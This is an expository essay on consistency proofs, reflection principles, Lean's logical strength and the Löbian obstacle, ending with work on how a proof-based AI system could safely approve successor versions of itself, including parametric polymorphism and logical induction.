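One theorem about whole numbers shows how close PA can come to a general statement without proving it. To form a Goodstein sequence, write the starting number as a sum of powers of 2, and write any exponents the same way. For example, 4 is 2². Change every 2 to a 3, which gives 3³ = 27, and subtract 1 to get 26. Written with powers of 3, this is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2. Change every 3 to a 4, which gives 42, and subtract 1 to get 41. The next terms are 60, 83 and 109. The sequence that starts from 3 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0, but the one from 4 climbs for so long that the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 121 million digits.

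Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. His proof replaces the base of each term with ω. The terms 4, 26 and 41 become ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 and ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base leaves these expressions the same, and subtracting 1 makes them smaller. They can't get smaller forever, so the sequence must reach 0.

Gentzen used this principle. PA proves it for towers up to any one fixed height, but not for all heights at once. Any particular starting number needs only a fixed height, so PA proves that the sequence from 4 reaches 0, and likewise for 5, 6 and so on. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA doesn't prove that the sequence from every starting number reaches 0.

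According to Gadsby's account, PA also proves that for every n, PA has a proof that the Goodstein sequence from n reaches 0. To derive the theorem from this, one needs to assume only that when PA proves a sequence reaches 0, the sequence does reach 0. This assumption is part of the reflection principle, and PA can't prove it. An auditor who trusts PA's proofs that calculations halt can therefore conclude that all Goodstein sequences reach 0, using nothing else beyond PA.

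### Consistency up to a given length

No auditor will read infinitely many proofs, so it might be enough to know that T has no proof of a contradiction with fewer than n symbols, for some large n. If T is consistent, it can prove this by checking that each shorter candidate proof fails, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with n.

A far shorter argument uses partial definitions of truth. Arithmetic can't define truth for all its sentences at once, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity. A proof with fewer than n symbols contains only sentences of limited complexity. PA can show that all the axioms in such a proof are true in this limited sense, that the rules preserve this kind of truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true in this sense. So the proof can't end in 0 = 1. In the 1980s Pavel Pudlák worked out that the full length of this argument grows only polynomially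 with n, as Freund and Grobner both report.

When a theory T proves that none of its own proofs of length up to n reaches a contradiction, the length of that proof has to grow with n. Harvey Friedman showed that it grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n, and Pudlák raised this lower bound to almost n for many theories. Short proofs in those theories therefore can't rule out contradictions in much longer ones, which is a finite counterpart of Gödel's theorem. Pudlák has also conjectured that Peano arithmetic (PA) has no polynomial-length proofs that considerably stronger theories are free of contradictions up to length n. If he is right, weak axioms limit even an auditor who only cares about proofs up to a certain length.

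None of this will reassure someone who suspects that T is inconsistent, because an inconsistent T proves every sentence, including the sentence that it has no short contradictions. A proof of Con(T) in T, if there were one, would fail to reassure them for the same reason. Such a proof is useful only to people who already accept the reasoning in it.

### Artemov's objection

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, thinks the usual reading of Gödel's theorem is wrong. In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024), he argues that PA does prove its own consistency if consistency is stated properly. The formula Con(PA) means that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. In some models of PA, the numbers include non-standard ones, but real proofs have ordinary numbers as codes. Artemov therefore treats consistency as an infinite series of sentences: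 "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025) develops the comparison between the formula and the series.

To prove an infinite series of sentences, Artemov requires a *selector*, a program that takes any number n and produces a proof of the nth sentence. He also requires a single proof in PA that the selector always succeeds. He points out that mathematicians already work this way when they prove that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial. His selector for consistency takes a derivation, defines truth for sentences no more complex than those in it, and shows that every line is true in this sense and 0 = 1 is not.

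A simpler case came from a question M. Vardi asked in 2021. The theory starts with PA, adds Con(PA), then adds the consistency of the result, and so on forever. Any derivation in the combined theory uses only finitely many of these axioms, so it belongs to some stage whose consistency is an axiom of the next. The combined theory therefore has a selector proof of its own consistency, even though it can't prove the single sentence that states its consistency.

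Few dispute the mathematics. Grobner extends it to ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice), and Chow (2019), in *Forward*, thinks this kind of result has long been known. The disagreement is about whether Artemov has proved consistency. Critics point out that any claim about all numbers can be read as including non-standard ones, and nobody considers the Riemann Hypothesis too strong for that reason.

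Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, raises a more damaging problem. A fairly weak theory proves that *every* theory with a little arithmetic, even PA + 0 = 1, proves each sentence in its own consistency series. If the theory is consistent, it can show by calculation, for any given n, that n doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1. If the theory is inconsistent, it proves everything, including these sentences. So the existence of such proofs doesn't distinguish a consistent theory from an inconsistent one.

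Artemov replied that this was a misunderstanding of his proposal. He rejects selectors that exploit the second case and accepts only those that formalise a genuine mathematical argument that the derivation contains no contradiction. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026) he adds that the usual approach also depends on an informal judgement, since someone has to decide that Con(PA) expresses consistency and a trick definition doesn't. That is a fair point, but it means that a checker given Artemov's formal proof can't tell whether it formalises a genuine argument.

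The more serious difficulty for an auditor is that each sentence in the series is easy to check without any of this, by looking at the last line of the derivation to see whether it is 0 = 1. The auditor lacks a guarantee about all the derivations that nobody has produced yet. PA proves that the selector will supply a proof of every sentence in the series, but deriving the general statement from this takes a reflection principle, as it does with Goodstein sequences. Freund objects on similar grounds that the series doesn't allow one to infer that PA's theorems of the form "every number has P" are true. Artemov called Freund's post mathematically correct but not quite relevant, because Hilbert's original programme of the 1920s concerned consistency, not this inference. He may be right about Hilbert, but an auditor needs the inference.

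Artemov also claims that his result removes a perceived logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. It may remove a misconception, but selector proofs add no new theorems to PA. Artemov also says that the value of such a proof depends on how much one already trusts the theory. Selector proofs are of limited help with stronger theories, too. Gadsby notes that PA has selector proofs of consistency for infinitely many theories that properly extend it, but Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently noticed that PA has none for PA + Con(PA) or any theory containing it.

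### Willard's weak theories

In papers beginning in the 1990s, Dan Willard instead kept the single consistency sentence and weakened the theory until Gödel's theorem no longer applied. Some of his theories prove that any two numbers have a sum, but they treat multiplication only as a relation and don't prove that any two numbers have a product.

This makes the derivability conditions harder to establish. The usual argument for condition 2 needs T to prove that any two proofs can be combined into one longer proof, whose code is roughly the product of the two codes. A theory that can't prove that products always exist can't carry out that argument. Willard also has to restrict the format of proofs, and in these versions the consistency sentence covers only proofs that don't use lemmas.

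A theory of this kind proves its own consistency because one of its axioms is, in effect, "these axioms, including this one, lead to no contradiction". Adding such an axiom to PA would make PA inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem. Willard showed that his theories remain consistent with it, even when they include every theorem of PA that has the form "every number has P", suitably rewritten. But his proof uses ordinary mathematics from outside those theories, and an auditor who wants a reason to believe the axiom has to rely on that proof.

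## What relative-consistency proofs give an auditor

Every consistency proof starts from assumptions, so logicians often settle for a relative-consistency proof, which shows that if theory S is consistent, then theory T is too. Such a proof normally gives a procedure that turns any proof of a contradiction in T into a proof of a contradiction in S.

The square root of −1 gives a small example of a relative-consistency proof. Someone who distrusts complex numbers but accepts real numbers can read "complex number" as "pair of real numbers". Pairs add term by term and multiply by the rule (a, b) × (c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc). The pair (0, 1) times itself is (−1, 0), which stands for −1. Every axiom about complex numbers becomes a provable statement about pairs. If anyone derived a contradiction from the complex numbers, translating the derivation line by line would produce a contradiction about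 the real numbers.

A very weak theory can usually verify such a procedure, even when S and T are both strong. It only has to prove that whenever the input is a proof of a contradiction in T, the output is a proof of a contradiction in S. This is a claim about calculations with strings of symbols. The usual argument is by induction on the number of lines in the input proof, and it doesn't require the objects S and T describe to exist. Primitive recursive arithmetic, the theory of calculation that Gentzen also relied on, is normally enough.

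### Gödel's constructible sets

The continuum hypothesis is the claim that any infinite set of real numbers can be paired one-to-one with either the whole numbers or all the real numbers, so there is no size in between. In 1938 Gödel proved that if ZF is consistent, so is ZFC with the continuum hypothesis added.

Gödel's proof uses the *constructible* sets, which are built in stages. Stage 0 is empty. Each new stage consists of the collections that a formula can pick out from the stage before, where the formula may mention particular sets in that earlier stage. Stage ω collects everything from the finite stages, and the construction continues through stage ω + 1 and far beyond. A formula of set theory can express "x is constructible", so his translation changes only two phrases. "For every x" becomes "for every constructible x", and "there is an x" becomes "there is a constructible x".

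ZF proves the translation of each of its own axioms. For example, one axiom is that any two sets x and y have a pair, a set whose only elements are x and y. Its translation is that any two constructible sets have a constructible pair. If x and y both belong to some stage, the formula "z = x or z = y" defines their pair over that stage, so the pair belongs to the next one.

ZF also proves the translation of the axiom of choice, although it doesn't prove the axiom itself. Each constructible set has a kind of address, made up of the stage where it first appears, the formula that picks it out and the earlier sets that the formula mentions. These addresses put all the constructible sets into a single order in which every nonempty set has a first element. One can then choose an element from each of infinitely many nonempty sets by taking the first.

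The continuum hypothesis takes more work. Gödel showed that every constructible set of whole numbers appears at a stage with only countably many stages before it ("countable" means no larger than the set of whole numbers). Each of these stages is countable, because there are only countably many formulas and countably many earlier sets for them to mention. The number of such stages is the smallest uncountable size, so there are at most that many constructible sets of whole numbers. Since sets of whole numbers can code real numbers, no size among the constructible sets lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers.

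Suppose a prover derives 0 = 1 from ZFC with the continuum hypothesis. The procedure translates every line of the derivation and, wherever the original line was an axiom, inserts a ZF proof of the translated axiom. The other translated lines still follow from earlier ones by the rules of logic, with a few filler steps added. ZF also refutes the translated last line, so the result is a contradiction in ZF.

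In 1963 Paul Cohen used a different method to prove the same for the *negation* of the continuum hypothesis. So if ZF is consistent, an auditor can add either the hypothesis or its negation to ZFC without creating a contradiction, but not both.

### Trust in consistency and trust in theorems

Gödel's result lets an auditor who trusts that ZF is consistent extend that trust to ZFC with the continuum hypothesis, without deciding whether the hypothesis is true. It doesn't help an auditor who doubts ZF, because it doesn't show that ZF is consistent. Trusting that the theory is consistent is enough for the auditor to accept its proofs of claims that every number has some checkable property, such as the Riemann Hypothesis.

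Two theories are *equiconsistent* if each is consistent whenever the other is. In a reply to Huỳnh (2021), in *inductive types = set theory?*, Mario Carneiro, a computer scientist who has studied the theory behind the proof assistant Lean, wrote of such pairs that "it's not philosophically coherent to doubt one more than the other". That is right for doubts about their consistency, but not for doubts about their theorems.

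The standard counterexample is ZFC and ZFC + not-Con(ZFC), which are equiconsistent for the same reason that PA + not-Con(PA) is consistent if PA is. But if ZFC is consistent, the larger theory proves the false statement that ZFC is inconsistent. Bresolin and Mamino remark in *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) that a proof in this theory would hardly persuade anyone that its conclusion is true.

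### How strong Lean is

AI systems now write many of their formal proofs in Lean, whose theory looks very different from ZFC. Every object in Lean has a type. A statement is also a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. Types also have types, so Lean arranges them in an endless series of universes, Type 0, Type 1, Type 2 and so on, each of which is an object of the next.

Carneiro measured the strength of this theory by comparing it with ZFC plus inaccessible cardinals, which are among the weaker large cardinals. An inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable size that one can't reach by taking all subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. If there is one, the sets built before that point satisfy all the axioms of ZFC. So ZFC with one inaccessible proves that ZFC is consistent, ZFC with two proves that ZFC with one is consistent, and so on.

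*Don't trust, verify* (Broekhoff, 2025) reproduces the abstract of Carneiro's 2019 thesis, which states that Lean is consistent if ZFC is consistent together with the axioms "there are n inaccessible cardinals" for each whole number n. The proof uses a model that interprets each Lean universe as all the sets below some inaccessible cardinal. Any Lean proof is finite and mentions only finitely many universes, so a contradiction in Lean would give a contradiction in ZFC with n inaccessibles for some n.

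The proof in the opposite direction represents sets inside Lean as trees. Each tree stands for the set whose elements are the sets its branches stand for, regardless of the branches' order or repetition. With the axiom of choice, n + 2 universes are enough to interpret ZFC with n inaccessibles, as Carneiro (2026) explains in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*. So the assumption in the thesis is the weakest possible, and an auditor who doesn't accept even one inaccessible cardinal gets no general assurance from this result that Lean is consistent.

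The thesis concerned an earlier version of Lean. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro warns that two features of Lean 4 change the theory enough that his proof no longer applies directly, though he says work by Ullrich covers some of the changes. Even a complete proof would be about the theory, not the program that checks proofs in it.

### From equal consistency to equal theorems

Suppose someone proves in Lean the twin prime conjecture, which says that beyond every number there are two primes that differ by 2. Like the Collatz conjecture, it could be false without any calculation showing that it is, so Carneiro's result alone doesn't justify believing it.

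Bresolin and Mamino fill this gap by proving that Lean and the set theory with inaccessibles prove the same sentences of second-order arithmetic, the language for statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. An auditor who believes the theorems of that set theory can therefore believe the twin prime conjecture if Lean proves it.

The proof uses the same two interpretations, but it must also show that they preserve the whole numbers, which not every interpretation does. For example, Lean can construct a model of ZFC + not-Con(ZFC) whose "whole numbers" include a non-standard one coding a contradiction in ZFC. Lean's usual type of whole numbers, Nat, contains no such number. Bresolin and Mamino show that the whole numbers in the tree model match Nat and that those in Carneiro's model match the whole numbers of set theory. They have checked the argument about the tree model in Lean.

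Second-order arithmetic covers much of everyday mathematics, including real numbers and continuous functions, but it doesn't cover the continuum hypothesis or statements about all functions on the real numbers. Carneiro and Paz (2024) discuss how statements independent of ZFC, such as the continuum hypothesis, are also independent in Lean.

Carneiro's thesis uses an infinite list of axioms: "there is one inaccessible", "there are two", and so on. Bresolin and Mamino instead use a single axiom, "there are infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals". These are different theories. The single axiom implies everything on the list and also proves, for all n at once, that ZFC with n inaccessibles is consistent. Any contradiction derived from the list would use only finitely many of its axioms, so it would already appear at some fixed n. The single axiom therefore proves the whole list consistent.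 By Gödel's second theorem, the list can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

Bresolin and Mamino must mean the list, because in their proof they take a theorem of the set theory and choose an n large enough for that theorem's proof, which is possible only with the list. With the single axiom, their theorem would be false, because the set theory would prove the consistency of the list, an arithmetical sentence that Lean doesn't prove. The logician James Hanson gives the careful version of the argument in a reply to Rute (2025), in *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?*. He points out that each arithmetical theorem needs only a model for its own n, not one model of the whole list.

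### New Foundations

In 1937 the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed a set theory called New Foundations, or NF. Set theories have to avoid Russell's paradox, which comes from the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Quine allowed a condition to define a set only if one can number its variables so that y's number is exactly one more than x's wherever "x is a member of y" appears, and the two numbers are the same wherever "x equals y" appears. The condition "x is not a member of x" fails this test. But "x equals x" passes, so NF has a set of everything, unlike ZFC.

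Nobody knew whether NF was consistent. Randall Holmes has claimed a proof since 2010, and Sky Wilshaw has now verified its difficult part in Lean. According to the Lean project's description, Con(NF)'s *New Foundations is consistent*, NF is consistent if and only if tangled type theory is. In that theory every set has a level, and its elements at *any one* lower level determine it. Two different sets must therefore differ in their elements at every lower level, which makes models hard to build. Lean has checked the construction of a model, but the step from there to NF is on paper, and so is the comparison of the formal statements with their intended meanings. The work in Lean also led to refinements in the details of the written construction, as a later version of *NF is Consistent* (2015) acknowledges.

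The result is also a relative-consistency proof. A contradiction in NF would yield one in tangled type theory, and Lean could confirm this by calculation. Since Lean also proves that tangled type theory has a model, Lean would then be inconsistent, and so would ZFC with some number of inaccessible cardinals.

This assumption is probably much stronger than the argument requires. In *Consistency strength bounds from Lean proofs* (2025), Hanson recalls Holmes's view that a theory weaker than ZFC should be enough, but the checked proof doesn't establish this. Counting the universes the proof uses wouldn't help much, since Hanson expects that method to give no better bound than ZFC with about one inaccessible cardinal.

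Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses, but a short list doesn't show that the proof's assumptions are weak, because much of Lean's strength is in its rules for constructing types, which aren't on the list. For example, Carneiro proved in Lean that the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false, implies the consistency of ZF. Lean lists no axioms for this proof. Excluded middle is an explicit hypothesis of the theorem, and the proof uses neither choice nor any universe above Type 1. But ZF can't prove that the fragment of Lean's theory used in the proof, together with excluded middle, is consistent, unless ZF is inconsistent.

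A theory's consistency does not establish that all its theorems are true. Ernst Specker showed in 1953 that NF proves the axiom of choice false, so its theorems about sets conflict with those of ZFC. An auditor who now believes that NF is consistent has no reason yet to conclude that the axiom of choice is false.

### Having a proof rewritten

Sometimes an auditor can use a proof from a stronger theory without accepting the extra axioms. A theory T that extends S is *conservative* over S for a given kind of sentence if S proves every sentence of that kind that T proves. The proof in S may be very different from the one in T.

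Gödel's translation, for example, leaves the meaning of an arithmetical sentence unchanged, because all whole numbers are constructible. If a prover uses choice and the continuum hypothesis to prove the twin prime conjecture, the translation turns the proof into one in ZF. An auditor who rejects both principles can ask for that proof and check it instead. The new proof is longer, but the translation works line by line, so a computer can still manage it.

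Inaccessible cardinals don't have this property. ZFC with one inaccessible proves Con(ZFC), a sentence of arithmetic that ZFC can't prove if ZFC is consistent. Therefore, no procedure can turn every Lean proof about whole numbers into a ZFC proof, though it may be possible to convert a particular one.

Kevin Buzzard is formalising a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. In his replies to Hanson, he insists that Andrew Wiles's original proof used no inaccessibles, but his own version will use them because they come with Lean's universes. Buzzard once hoped that a program could confirm afterwards that such a proof works in ZFC. Carneiro wrote a program to count the universes in Lean proofs, and Buzzard recalls that it found Type 4 in the proof of a trivial fact about finite sets. Even defining a group involves a function into a universe. Carneiro thinks a program might replace the universes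 with smaller sets that serve the same purpose in a given proof, but he says his solutions so far aren't great.

Rewriting Lean proofs in a set theory with inaccessible cardinals is possible in principle. Bresolin and Mamino suggest translating them for Isabelle/ZF, a proof assistant based on set theory, but they aren't sure the result would be practical, and someone would first have to formalise Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF. The translation would mainly help an auditor who accepts inaccessibles but would rather not rely on Lean.

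### The cost in length

Even when a theory is conservative, the rewritten proof may be far too long to use. The theory ACA₀, for example, adds to PA the sets of whole numbers that arithmetical formulas define. It proves no new sentences about whole numbers alone, but some of its proofs are vastly shorter. For any n, ACA₀ has a fairly short proof that PA has no proof of a contradiction with length up to a tower of n twos (2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on). PA's own proof of this must be at least as long as some fixed power of that tower, by the lower bound of Friedman and Pudlák. A tower of five twos has 19,729 digits.

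George Boolos gave an especially simple example in 1987, in a paper called *A Curious Inference*. It has five premises:

1. f(n, 1) = 2, for every n.
2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2, for every x.
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x)), for all n and x.
4. The number 1 has property D.
5. If x has D, then x + 1 has D.

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has property D. The first three premises imply that f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2 to the power x, and f(3, x) is a tower of x twos. f(4, 4) is already a tower of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

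The obvious proof starts from 1 and applies premise 5 until it reaches f(5, 5). Shorter proofs exist, but Boolos showed that any proof in ordinary first-order logic, which can generalise about numbers but not about their properties, has at least as many symbols as the value of the tower of 65,536 twos.

In second-order logic, which can also generalise about properties, a proof fits on a page. Call a number *reachable* if it has every property that 1 has and that passes from each number to the next. D is such a property, so every reachable number has D, and it is enough to show that f(5, 5) is reachable. f(1, 1) is 2, which is reachable, and each later value of f(1, x) is two more than the one before, so those values are reachable too. Now suppose f(n, x) is reachable for every reachable x. Then f(n + 1, 1) is 2 again, and by premise 3 each later value is f(n, …) applied to the previous one,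 so these values are also reachable. The result therefore holds for each n in turn, including n = 5, so f(5, 5) has D.

Second-order logic is conservative here, because first-order logic can prove every valid inference stated in its language. But although a first-order proof exists, an auditor who insists on it will never receive it.

Suppose a prover supplies an ACA₀ proof of the twin prime conjecture. The auditor can check this proof, and a theory as weak as primitive recursive arithmetic proves that ACA₀ is conservative over PA for arithmetical sentences like this one. So PA proves the conjecture too, even if its shortest proof is too long for anyone to write down. To conclude that the conjecture is true, the auditor then needs the reflection principle only for PA, not for ACA₀.

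## Approving a successor system of equal strength

A person who believes the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) can easily accept the reflection principle for PA, but a machine that acts only on what it can prove in PA cannot. This becomes a problem if the machine must decide whether to rely on another machine that also reasons in PA, such as its own next version. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) gives the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version.

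### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose the system reasons in a theory T and acts only after proving in T that the action is safe, meaning that it will never lead to the file being lost. Installing a successor is also an action. The successor follows the same rule with its own theory, T′, and should find useful actions that its predecessor never considered, so the predecessor can't check them one by one. It has to prove a general statement: for every action, if T′ proves that the action is safe, then it is safe.

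If T′ is the same as T, this statement is part of the reflection principle for T. By Löb's theorem, T proves it for a given action only if T also proves that the action is safe. So if T proved the general statement, it would prove every action safe, including overwriting the file immediately. T also proves that this action is unsafe, so T would be inconsistent. By this standard, a consistent system can't approve even an exact copy of itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 as the Löbian obstacle.

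The system can still approve a successor with a weaker theory. If the file is ever lost, a step-by-step calculation of the system's behavior will show it, so the successor's proofs of safety are reliable as long as its theory is consistent. Let T0 be PA, T1 be T0 plus Con(T0), T2 be T1 plus Con(T1), and T3 be T2 plus Con(T2). A system that uses T3 has Con(T2) as an axiom, so it can install a successor that uses T2. That successor can install one that uses T1, which can install one that uses T0. The chain stops there because PA doesn't prove Con(PA). PA does prove the consistency of some theories with less induction, but a successor that used one of those would be weaker still.

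A designer could start from a theory that includes Con(T0), Con(T1), Con(T2) and so on for every finite level. A system using that theory could install a successor at any finite level, even one million, but each later successor would have to be at a lower level than the last, until the levels ran out. Fallenstein and Kumar mention that Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied much longer sequences, with levels such as ω² + 3. These don't help either, because a descent through such levels always ends, as in Goodstein's theorem.

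Two systems also cannot avoid the obstacle by approving each other. If T proves that U's theorems are true, and U proves the same about T, then T can confirm U's proof by calculation and conclude that its own theorems are true. Löb's theorem then applies as before.

### Keeping the approval mechanism fixed

Fallenstein and Kumar describe a simple restriction that avoids the obstacle. The operating system accepts an update only if a proof shows that the new version is safe until its next replacement, and a code comparison shows that the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, is unchanged. The people who certify the first version have to establish that the checker works and that its theory proves only true statements about safety. They never have to repeat this, whatever else the updates change.

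The obstacle therefore arises only if updates can change the mechanism that approves updates. A reader commenting on *seeking collaborators*, Abram Demski's 2024 call for help with this research, asks how much the obstacle matters for an AI system whose learning algorithm has a fixed top level but can still become very powerful. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers a related restriction, in which the second agent may think but not act. The first agent then has to approve only particular conclusions, not every conclusion the second might reach. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean making part of its source code off limits, which would prevent the machine from ever improving that part.

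### Leaving the number of levels open

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed *parametric polymorphism* as a way to let the approval mechanism change too. The designer leaves each version's level in the chain as a variable instead of fixing it, and requires proofs that hold for every value.

A version of the operating system is "safe for t replacements" if neither it nor any later version loses the file during the next t replacements. A version v may install a version w only if PA proves that, for every t, w is safe for t replacements if T(t) is consistent.

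To show that v meets its own condition, someone must first prove that v is safe until it replaces itself, which is the case t = 0. The argument for larger numbers of replacements is as follows.

1. Suppose T(t+1) is consistent and v installs w. By the rule, PA proves that if T(t) is consistent, then w is safe for t replacements.
2. T(t+1) includes PA and has Con(T(t)) as an axiom, so it proves that w is safe for t replacements.
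3. Since T(t+1) is consistent, this claim about safety is true, as in the descending chain.
4. If every w that v can install is safe for t replacements, then v is safe for t + 1.

PA can carry out this argument, so v can install an exact copy of itself, and the copy can do the same. Every version uses PA, with no loss of strength.

But PA proves only that v is safe if certain theories are consistent, and it can't prove that they are. The system has to act on this conditional proof, which is a lower standard than the one it started with. A person who believes the axioms of PA can reasonably supply the missing assumption. If those axioms are true, then Con(PA) is true, so T1 has only true axioms, and the same argument applies to each later theory in the chain.

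In a discussion of *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, one participant relays some readers' suspicion that such a chain must be finite, because some agent far along the chain will discover that the unknown level is too low and fail to build an equally strong successor. Another replies that such an agent never discovers anything about the level and can always build the next one. The argument above supports the reply, because no step depends on knowing t.

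### The attempt in HOL4

HOL4 is a proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), a theory weaker than ZFC. Fallenstein and Kumar programmed it to prove sentences of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". They formalised HOL inside itself, so there is an outer HOL, in which HOL4 proves theorems, and an inner HOL, which those theorems are about.

Their method assumes a strongly inaccessible cardinal, which supplies enough sets to interpret the inner HOL. An earlier theorem shows that whatever the inner HOL proves is true in every such interpretation. The program then builds an interpretation in which each symbol in φ has the same meaning as in the outer HOL. For example, "the next number after" refers to the same function in both. So if the inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true. The code for this is about 1,800 lines long, with about 1,000 lines of supporting proof script.

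The result covers almost any sentence, including ones that no calculation could refute. But it doesn't apply to proofs that themselves use the inaccessible cardinal. If φ mentions the collection of sets that supplies the interpretation, the program ends up assuming that the collection is smaller than itself. Using a second collection for φ avoids this but requires a second, larger inaccessible cardinal. In general, trusting proofs that assume n inaccessible cardinals requires n + 1 of them, so the Löbian descent recurs.

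Fallenstein and Kumar therefore added a form of polymorphism, with "there are t nested inaccessible cardinals" in place of "T(t) is consistent". Trusting a successor's proof takes one more cardinal, but each replacement leaves one fewer replacement to cover, so the two changes cancel. Whoever certifies the first version still has to assume that there are enough inaccessible cardinals for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that a Mahlo cardinal, a much stronger assumption, would be more than enough. These are strong assumptions for keeping one file safe, since the version in arithmetic needs only the consistency of theories that anyone who believes PA already accepts, but they allow reflection for far more kinds of claims.

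They postponed building an actual self-replacing system. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein worked, the programming ran into difficulties that were not obvious from the theory. The most important came from definitions in HOL that apply to many types at once.

### Accepting a checker that proves nothing new

Under a less demanding approach, the old checker accepts a new one if it can prove that the new checker proves only theorems the old one could also have proved. It doesn't have to prove that any of those theorems are true, so Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle, and an exact copy of the old checker passes trivially.

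Fallenstein and Kumar note that the theorem prover Milawa works like this and lets users replace its entire proof checker. A new checker might accept "83 × 97 = 8051, by arithmetic" as a single line where the old one required every step. The benefit is mostly speed. Fallenstein and Kumar cite a review by John Harrison that found no evidence that this kind of reflection ever makes an otherwise infeasible proof technique feasible, though he conceded that the speed-up can be significant.

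Under this rule, the successor can never prove anything the first checker couldn't. The rule also rejects some harmless successors. For example, suppose a checker for PA also searches for a contradiction in ZFC, and starts accepting everything if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, this checker will never accept an invalid proof, but PA can't prove that, so the first checker rejects it.

The rule can also fail badly if the first theory is consistent but has false theorems. PA + not-Con(PA) proves that PA is inconsistent, and therefore that PA + not-Con(PA) itself proves every sentence. A checker for this theory would derive that it could have proved anything a new checker might accept, so it would approve any successor, even one that accepts 0 = 1.

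Before approving a successor, the designer can require a definite procedure that turns each of the successor's proofs into one the old checker accepts. Relative-consistency proofs use the same kind of procedure. If the old checker's theory proves that the procedure works, that theory only needs to be consistent for the proof to be reliable. The successor is then as trustworthy as the old checker, but the reason to trust the old checker still has to come from outside it.

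*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that several logics of knowledge and belief common in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about themselves, and it proposes two weaker replacements. These replacements don't help a system for which believing a sentence means proving it in PA, because PA meets the conditions for Löb's theorem.

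### A probability assignment that describes itself

All these rules deal in proofs. A system that accepted high probability instead of certainty might be able to say more about itself.

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that this partly works. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) explains that a language can't define truth for all its own sentences, but it can contain a symbol P for their probabilities. Their reflection principle says that if the probability of φ is strictly between two fractions a and b, then the sentence "P(φ) is strictly between a and b" has probability 1.

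If a sentence L is equivalent to "P(L) is less than 0.5", then P(L) must be exactly 0.5. If L had probability 0.4, then "P(L) is less than 0.5" would have probability 1, and so would L, which is a contradiction. If L had probability 0.6, then "P(L) is more than 0.5" would have probability 1, so L would have probability 0, which is also a contradiction. The same argument rules out every other value. The assignment P therefore gives probability 1 to P(L) being within a millionth of 0.5, but only probability 0.5 to P(L) being below 0.5.

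So the assignment describes itself to any precision short of exactness. This has three drawbacks. First, no program can compute the assignment, even roughly, because a rough approximation would be enough to separate the sentences PA proves from those it refutes, which no program can do. The proof shows that such an assignment exists but gives no way to find it.

Second, the assignment gives probability 1 to some false statements. Let G be equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1". If G had probability below 1, the principle would give G probability 1, so G must have probability 1 and is therefore false. Because the assignment gives G probability 1, it gives probability 1 to P(G) being less than 1. It also gives probability 1 to P(G) being above 0.9, above 0.99 and so on. These statements can all hold only if P(G) falls short of 1 by a non-standard number smaller than any ordinary fraction. *reflective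 probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* concludes that every assignment of this kind gives probability zero to the whole numbers being just the ordinary ones.

The third drawback is the most serious for approving a successor. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that every coherent probability assignment satisfying the reflection principle gives probability zero to the statement that it both is coherent and satisfies a version of the principle written in its own language. A system using the principle to justify relying on a copy of itself would therefore have to assume a statement to which it assigns probability zero.

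### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues replaced this ideal assignment with one that a program can compute and improve over time. The program sets a price for each sentence every day, as a slow theorem prover publishes more and more theorems of a theory such as PA. A share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70%. The program is a *logical inductor* if no reasonably fast trading program can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only limited losses.

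Suppose a program quickly writes down one theorem of PA a day, without proofs. If the price of each day's theorem stayed below 90 cents, a trader could buy every one and collect a dollar for each when the theorem prover eventually proved it. The prices must therefore approach a dollar, even if the proofs appear much later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who, after verifying enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas, begins to trust the rest. The inductor is like an auditor who relies on a prover's record for claims still too hard to check.

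The inductor also gains limited confidence in PA. Critch's slides, also called *Logical Induction*, state that the probability it assigns on day n to PA having no proof of a contradiction in n or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds if the bound on proof length is any computable function of n, however fast it grows. But the probability of Con(PA) itself never approaches 1, because a logical inductor's probability for a sentence approaches 1 only if its theory can prove that sentence.

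The inductor can also set prices for sentences about its own future prices. Suppose a digit of π is too far out for any quick method to predict. Today's price for the claim that the digit is even is about 50 cents. The inductor's best estimate of the price on a much later day, when it will have had time to calculate the digit, is also about 50 cents.

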